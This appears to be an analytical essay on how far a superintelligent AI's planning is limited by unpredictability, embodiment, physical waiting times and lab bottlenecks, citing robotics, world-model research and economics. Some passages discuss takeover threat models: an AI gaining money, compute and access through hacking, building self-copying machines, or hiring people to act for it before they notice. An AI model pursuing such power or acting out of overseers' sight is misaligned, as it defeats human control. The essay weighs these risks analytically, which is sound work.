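A planner can also choose actions whose results depend little on events the planner can't predict. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain can carry an umbrella, and a company that can't foresee the next recession can keep some cash in reserve.

Suppose four futures are equally likely. Each has a special plan that earns 100 if that future arrives and nothing otherwise, while a robust plan earns 40 in all four. A planner with no idea which future is coming does best with the robust plan, because a special plan earns only 25 on average. A planner that can pick the right future more than 40% of the time does better with the special plans, and a perfect forecaster earns 100. Robust plans therefore make up for much of the disadvantage of poor forecasting, but a better forecaster still has an advantage.

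This matters for the danger that Barak and Edelman discuss, because money, computing power and access to other people's systems are useful in almost any future. An AI that was much better than people at hacking could acquire all three without forecasting the next decade. Barak and Edelman reply that defenders will have powerful AI too, and could use it to make their systems much harder to attack. AI Impacts doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, since people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. Chaos theory can't settle this disagreement, because both sides would face the same unpredictable world. The outcome would depend on how good each side's tools were and how quickly each side could use them.

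## Does planning in the world need a body, and how much does the world slow it down?

A planner that predicts well still has to act, and people who doubt that a brilliant machine could achieve much in the physical world usually rely on one of three claims:

- Thinking depends on having a body, so a program that has only ever processed text can't really understand or plan.
- Physical skill comes only from physical practice, so nobody learns to carry a full cup by reading about it.
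- Acting in the world takes time that no amount of thought can remove. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, whoever ordered it.

Any of these could be true without the others. A machine might plan very well without a body, be bad at physical tasks like folding laundry, and still have to wait for concrete to set when it builds something.

### Robots without plans

STRIPS, the planning language from 1971, grew out of work on Shakey, a robot that built a model of the rooms around it, searched for a plan and then carried it out. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought this was the wrong way to build an intelligent machine. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that a robot hardly needs an internal model because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot only has to look at it often enough.

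Brooks built his robots from layers of simple behaviours. In one called Allen, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Another robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices at MIT. The part that found the cans drove the robot up to one and stopped. The arm began to reach whenever the wheels had stopped turning, without any signal from the part that found the can.

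Some living things work in a similar way. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, describes a white blood cell chasing bacteria in a dish. The cell has no nervous system, planned route or world model, but it catches the bacteria by repeatedly sensing and moving.

Brooks based a second argument on the history of life. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he pointed out that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while people have had writing for only about 5,000 years. He inferred that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move and react to its surroundings. He concluded that researchers should start by building machines that can move and react.

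The time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor guide to how hard that ability is to engineer. Evolution never produced an animal on wheels, though wheels are easy to build. AI has also developed in the opposite order from the one Brooks recommended, since language models learned to write programs and prove theorems before any robot could reliably tidy a kitchen.

His robots show that behaviour can look planned when it involves almost no planning. But a robot that reacts only to what it senses has trouble when it can't sense the relevant facts. For example, nothing in an office in June will prompt it to book a hall for a conference in September.

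### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. To explain this, now called *Moravec's paradox*, he argued that animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years. These skills are now so good, and so unconscious, that people don't notice how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are bad at it and find it impressive.

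AI has continued to advance faster in intellectual work than in physical work. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* notes that AI disrupted mathematics before trucking. An AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, while slightly more Americans drive long-distance trucks than a decade ago. Hyperdimensional's *A Cascade of Conscientiousness* lists self-driving taxis in a handful of American cities among the few concrete examples of a comparable revolution in the physical world.

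The paradox that AI handles proofs better than housework may partly reflect the available training data. The internet contains a great deal of written reasoning but almost no record of physical details such as how hard people's fingers press on an egg. If that is the main obstacle, better data could close the gap.

Yann LeCun, who denies that human intelligence is general, thinks language models succeeded "because language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). They can pass the bar exam, he said, but there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. He argues that planning requires predicting the consequences of one's actions, that current systems lack the world models to do this, and that text alone will never supply them. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, hopes to learn such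 models from video.

LeCun has often supported this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. That text would take a person many thousands of years to read.

But the amount of raw data is a poor measure of how much anyone learns from it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human senses gather at least a billion bits a second, while human behaviour has a throughput of only about 10 bits a second. At that lower rate, the child's 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes. Nobody has explained why the gap is so large, but much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and a child learns very little from an hour of looking at a wall. Picking out the useful part is hard. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), a post about robot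 learning, argues that video is not enough without the other senses, and that no existing method can compress a billion bits of mixed sensory data a second in real time.

### Minds with little or no body

In 2026 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that cognitive and physical intelligence can be separated. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she had listed the belief that "intelligence is all in the brain" among the common fallacies of AI. Such doubts come partly from the way people talk. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson pointed out that people speak of affection as warmth and importance as size, which suggests that abstract ideas develop from bodily experience.

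Intelligence can develop despite severe limits on sensing or movement. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, but earned a degree and wrote a dozen books. Studies of children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, have found average intelligence in the normal range, although many never walk. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested five people born without arms and found that they recognised and anticipated other people's hand movements as well as anyone else. They are unlikely to have done this by mentally rehearsing the movements, since they had never made them.

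All of these people had bodies. Keller learned language through touch, and everyone's brain evolved in ancestors who had to find food. So the cases are strong evidence that no particular sense or limb is necessary for thought, but weaker evidence that a mind could think without any of them.

Language models are a more direct test, because a model trained only on text has never sensed or moved anything. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. They could read the positions of the pieces from the activity inside the model. When they altered this internal representation, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It had learned something like a world model from text alone, although an Othello board is far simpler than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

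Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at planning problems with random names also counts against the claim that planning needs a body, because solving them requires keeping track of what each action does. But Gemini is trained on images and video as well as text, and the problems state every rule in advance, so its success doesn't show whether training on text alone would be enough for planning in an unfamiliar building.

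In a 2025 study of what text leaves out, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how language models and people rated over 4,000 words. The models' ratings were close to people's on qualities such as how pleasant a thing is, less close on how it looks or smells, and least close on which parts of the body people use with it. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual qualities.

Embodied experience may therefore be necessary somewhere in the process, but a system can learn much of what it teaches from people's written accounts. Knowledge of movement seems hardest to learn this way, and it matters more for carrying a cup than for planning a merger.

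The case of Ian Waterman suggests that conscious planning can make up for much of the loss of bodily sensation, but only slowly and after a great deal of physical practice. At 19, he lost all sense of touch and limb position below the neck after an infection. He could still move his muscles, but at first he couldn't even sit up. He learned to walk again over many months by watching his limbs and consciously planning each movement, and he fell over if the lights went out.

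### How a robot plans with a learned world model

Most robots need practice too, but it doesn't have to be practice at the task itself. A robot can learn from video how scenes generally change, then use a small amount of experience to learn how its own movements change them. To carry out a task, it repeats five steps:

1. It encodes the camera image as a list of numbers that summarises the scene. It encodes a picture of the goal in the same way.
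2. It proposes many possible sequences of movements.
3. For each one, its world model predicts the encoding of the scene that would result.
4. It scores each sequence by how close the predicted scene is to the goal.
5. It carries out the first movement of the best sequence, looks again and starts over.

If z is the encoding of the current scene, g is that of the goal and P is the prediction model, the robot looks for the movements a₁, a₂, … that minimise the distance

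| P(z, a₁, a₂, …) − g |

The robot never has to predict the picture itself. A good encoding can leave out details that don't matter for moving a cup, such as whether a leaf outside the window will flutter. This is the main way LeCun's approach differs from video generators, which predict every pixel.

The best-known system of this kind is V-JEPA 2, which Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta, including LeCun, presented in 2025. They trained the encoder on over a million hours of internet video, then trained the prediction model on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. They tested it on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, and compared it with Octo, a robot model that maps images directly to movements without predicting the results.

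| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup to a position | 75% | 15% |
| Carry a box to a position | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The world model clearly helped, but with ten attempts per task in each laboratory, luck could have affected the results a lot. The tasks were also simple. An arm moving above an open table rarely faces the worst cases, where finding a path for a jointed body is very hard.

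The system took about 16 seconds to plan each movement. It evaluated 800 possible movements in each of ten rounds, concentrating on the most promising ones from the round before, so it predicted about 8,000 outcomes at 2 milliseconds each. At that rate, a task of 18 movements would need nearly five minutes of planning. Nvidia's Cosmos, a rival world model that generated video, took four minutes per movement to evaluate a tenth as many possibilities, and never managed to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere.

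People also helped V-JEPA 2 plan how to pick up and put down objects by supplying pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the hand holding the cup. Planning without these pictures is hard because reaching for the cup can take the scene further from the goal before bringing it closer. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) added a second world model that predicts in larger steps and proposes the intermediate stages itself. Given only a picture of the final goal, the robot picked up and placed an object in 70% of attempts, compared with none when it used a single world model.

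Planning has also become faster. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model with only about 15 million parameters that plans up to 48 times faster than systems built on large pre-trained encoders, with similar success on simple control tasks. Nvidia's DreamZero (2026) predicts upcoming video and the robot's movements together instead of comparing thousands of options. It can update those movements about seven times a second.

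Seven updates a second may be enough to fold a shirt but too few to catch a falling glass. Animals get around this limit by using several systems at once. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Liu et al., 2019) examines how nervous systems achieve fast and accurate control with parts that are fast or accurate but not both. A mountain biker, for instance, plans a route by eye while quick reflexes deal with the bumps. A robot could likewise combine a slow planner with fast reactions like those of Brooks's robots.

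Text is also useful to robots. In the interview transcript *OpenAI's former Head of Research, Bob McGrew* (2025), McGrew explains that language models make it much easier to describe a task to a robot, and that the vision systems connected to them give the robot a head start on generic tasks. So knowledge that a machine acquired without a body can reduce the physical practice it needs later, even if it can't replace all of that practice.

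### Amdahl's law

A machine with perfect physical skills would still have to wait for things to happen. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is a case of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction w of a project's time is waiting that nobody can shorten, and the rest becomes k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

Suppose a project takes ten years, two of which are spent waiting for materials, construction and experiments. A machine that thinks a hundred times as fast as people reduces the other eight years to 29 days, so the project takes about two years and one month, which is 4.8 times as fast. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast raises the speedup to 4.98, and it stays below five however fast the machine thinks.

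Shortening the waits then helps far more than thinking faster. Halving the project's two years of waiting would let the machine with the hundredfold advantage finish 9.3 times as fast as people, instead of 4.8 times.

*Cradle's CEO on the AI agent boom*, in R&D World, reports that Novo Nordisk now drafts clinical study reports in minutes, which used to take a team of writers weeks. But bringing a drug from discovery to launch still takes more than a decade. If writing reports accounts for six months of a ten-year project, doing it instantly saves 5% of the time.

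Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. The same formula implies that this tenfold acceleration is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up less than a tenth of the time biology takes now, or if better researchers find ways to wait less.

### Los Alamos and the bulldozers

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) argues that the United States already tried gathering geniuses in one place when it brought Niels Bohr, Richard Feynman and Robert Oppenheimer to Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, Los Alamos accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of nearly $2 billion. About 80% went to the plants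 in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium.

These figures are good evidence that a design is useless without factories, but a share of the cost isn't the same as a share of the time, and neither measures what better thinking could have saved. The project built plants for three ways of enriching uranium, and reactors for making plutonium, partly because nobody knew which would work soon enough. Planners who had known could have spent the 80% differently, but they would still have needed a very large factory.

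Like Thorstad, Mukunda expects diminishing returns, but his reason is that people use AI first where feedback is quick and clear. The remaining problems, such as curing cancer, involve experiments on living things, which can take years to respond. He notes that Amodei has made a similar point about particle physicists, who have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

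McGrew applies the argument to AI research itself. InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* ("Superintelligence runs into the physical world", 2026) summarises his interview on the No Priors podcast. He rejects the calculation that automating 90% of researchers' work would make progress ten times as fast, and automating 99% a hundred times. He says that even in 2024, OpenAI was held back by how many chips it had, where they were and how they were connected, not by a shortage of engineers.

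McGrew estimates that AI companies now get about 35% of the possible benefit from the chips they use for research. Fully automated researchers might raise this to 90%, which would make research about 2.6 times as productive. He compares the gain to the step from GPT-4o to reasoning models such as o3. But going from 90% to 99% would add only another 10%, and after that the company would need more chips. He thinks even an AI that could design a structure to capture all of a star's energy would first have to find bulldozers to clear the site for a bulldozer factory.

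McGrew's conclusion depends heavily on the 35% figure. Estimating it requires knowing the best possible use of a chip, and a researcher may find an experiment that answers the same question with a hundredth of the computation. McGrew also has an interest in the answer, because he now runs Arda, a company that automates factories. But he had unusually direct experience of what limited progress at a leading laboratory, and his main point would hold even if the true figure were 10%, because the gain would be larger but still limited.

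In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) thinks AI research stands apart because its results can be checked quickly. For example, researchers can measure how well a model predicts unseen text, or how fast it masters a video game it has never played, and improvements on such measures tend to carry over to other tasks. He accepts that AI is currently worse than people at almost everything, but expects it to become good at AI research first and to use that skill to improve at everything else. If he is right, slow medical experiments will delay what very capable machines can do in medicine, but not the arrival of those machines. The measurements Patel describes would still require the chips McGrew discusses.

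### Sensors and actuators

Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, suggests comparing fields by how quickly a machine can act on the world and see the result. A program can compile a large codebase and get detailed error messages within milliseconds. Hiring someone to order a protein from a laboratory takes far longer and returns much less information.

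Quinn thinks this explains why many people can easily imagine AI taking over office work or hacking, but not building tiny self-copying machines. An early and extreme fear was that an AI might build such machines within seconds of reaching a certain level of intelligence. To do that, it would have to get the design right on the first attempt. An AI that had to rely on trial and error would need years of laboratory work, and people might notice.

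In an earlier note, *failure mode can be understood as trying to aristotle the problem*, Quinn asks whether one could prove a lower limit on how many times a system must act and observe to solve a given problem. Suppose, for example, that exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and that each test takes a week and has two possible results. Nine tests can distinguish at most 2⁹, or 512, cases, so any system, however intelligent, needs at least ten to be sure of finding the compound, unless it already knows something about which compounds are likely to work.

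Sensors also set limits. In *Interface bound agents #3*, billjackson7 gives the example of an AI that receives sound as a series of measurements. With 8,000 measurements a second, it can follow speech, as over a telephone. With 100, it can capture only frequencies up to 50 hertz, which is enough for Morse code but doesn't give it the information it needs to follow speech.

As Plesa explains, the best method for studying a white blood cell is to kill it and measure 20,000 variables once. Other instruments can follow a living cell, but no instrument can measure many variables quickly without harming the cell. An AI used to predict what the cell would do next would therefore have too few observations, although it could help design a better instrument.

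Other limits come from chemistry and physics. According to Clamons, in *Metaphors for Biology*, water diffuses across a bacterium in about a millisecond and across the width of a human hair in about ten seconds. Diffusing a hundred times as far takes 10,000 times as long, so water would take more than a day to diffuse one centimetre. Chemists can avoid this delay by stirring, which isn't possible inside a tumour.

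### Getting more from each experiment

Better planners can spend much less time waiting for results. Suppose one of 1,024 compounds works and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time will take about 512 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. A better planner could mix half of the compounds together and test the mixture to learn which half contains the right one. Repeating this with the remaining compounds will find it in ten weeks.

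Preparing all ten mixtures in advance and testing them at the same time is faster still. Each compound gets a binary number from 0 to 1,023 and goes into the first mixture if its first digit is 1, the second if its second digit is 1, and so on. Each result then gives one digit of the right compound's number, and all ten results arrive after one week. The total has fallen from ten years to one week without making any test faster. This works only if the compounds don't interfere with one another, and nothing can reduce the total below the week that a single test takes.

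Laboratories already run far more experiments in parallel than they used to. R&D World's *As AI floods drug discovery with designs, Twist uses DNA chips* describes a project in which researchers designed nearly 300,000 antibodies by computer and sent the best 100,000 to the company Twist Bioscience for testing. Twist's chief executive, Emily Leproust, says that scientists used to try about 100. Leproust, whose company sells antibody testing, agrees with the sceptics that laboratory work is now the hard part.

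In another case from early 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it chose over 36,000 combinations of ingredients for making proteins without living cells. It worked in six rounds, using the results of each to design the next, and reduced the cost of the protein by 40%. At one test an hour, the same experiments would have taken four years.

Parallel tests help less when each stage depends on the last, or when the thing being studied is slow. Finding out whether a treatment prevents cancer from returning within five years takes five years, whether the trial has 100 patients or 100,000. Researchers can sometimes find an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts the result. But to show that it is reliable, they usually have to wait for at least one long trial to finish.

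Simulation can replace some experiments. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that an AI can play through a simulated environment billions of times. In a podcast that Shapira discusses in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, the investor Martin Casado doubts that simulation will take machines very far, because "the only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe". Shapira replies that intelligence is better understood as the ability to hit tiny, valuable targets in an enormous space of possibilities.

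Casado is right about perfect simulations, but engineers seldom need one. The Wright brothers tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which imitates only a few features of flight. Samuel Langley had 50,000 dollars of government money and an engine four times as powerful as theirs, but the small models he relied on did not behave like the full-sized aircraft, which fell into the Potomac. Mukunda tells the story to show the value of constant correction. It also shows that a simple simulation can save years if it captures the right features and mislead its user if it doesn't. Engineers need some real test flights to find out which.

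A machine without a body can also act through people. Quinn's example of paying someone to order a protein needs no robot, and an AI that can write emails and make payments can hire builders, technicians and drivers. People also adapt quickly to new tasks. McGrew says that a factory can retrain a worker in a day and introduce a new design by hand within seven days, while a conventional automated line takes half a year to build and may be useless once the shape of a part changes. Hiring people therefore removes much of the need for robots, although people work at human speed and can refuse, ask questions or call the police.

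Some delays come from law rather than physics. Hyperdimensional describes environmental permits, land-use rules and other regulations as the main obstacle to building and spreading physical technologies in America. A government could quickly abolish a two-year wait for a permit, but it can't abolish the time concrete takes to harden. Many of the rules exist for good reasons, however, and a faster planner could change them only by persuading people.

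Over longer periods, machines could also build more of whatever they are short of. McGrew expects factories that design and build other factories. If each factory could build one copy of itself a year, a single factory would become 1,024 in ten years and about a million in twenty. If a better design cut the copying time to six months, it would take ten years to reach a million, though the first copy would still take six months.
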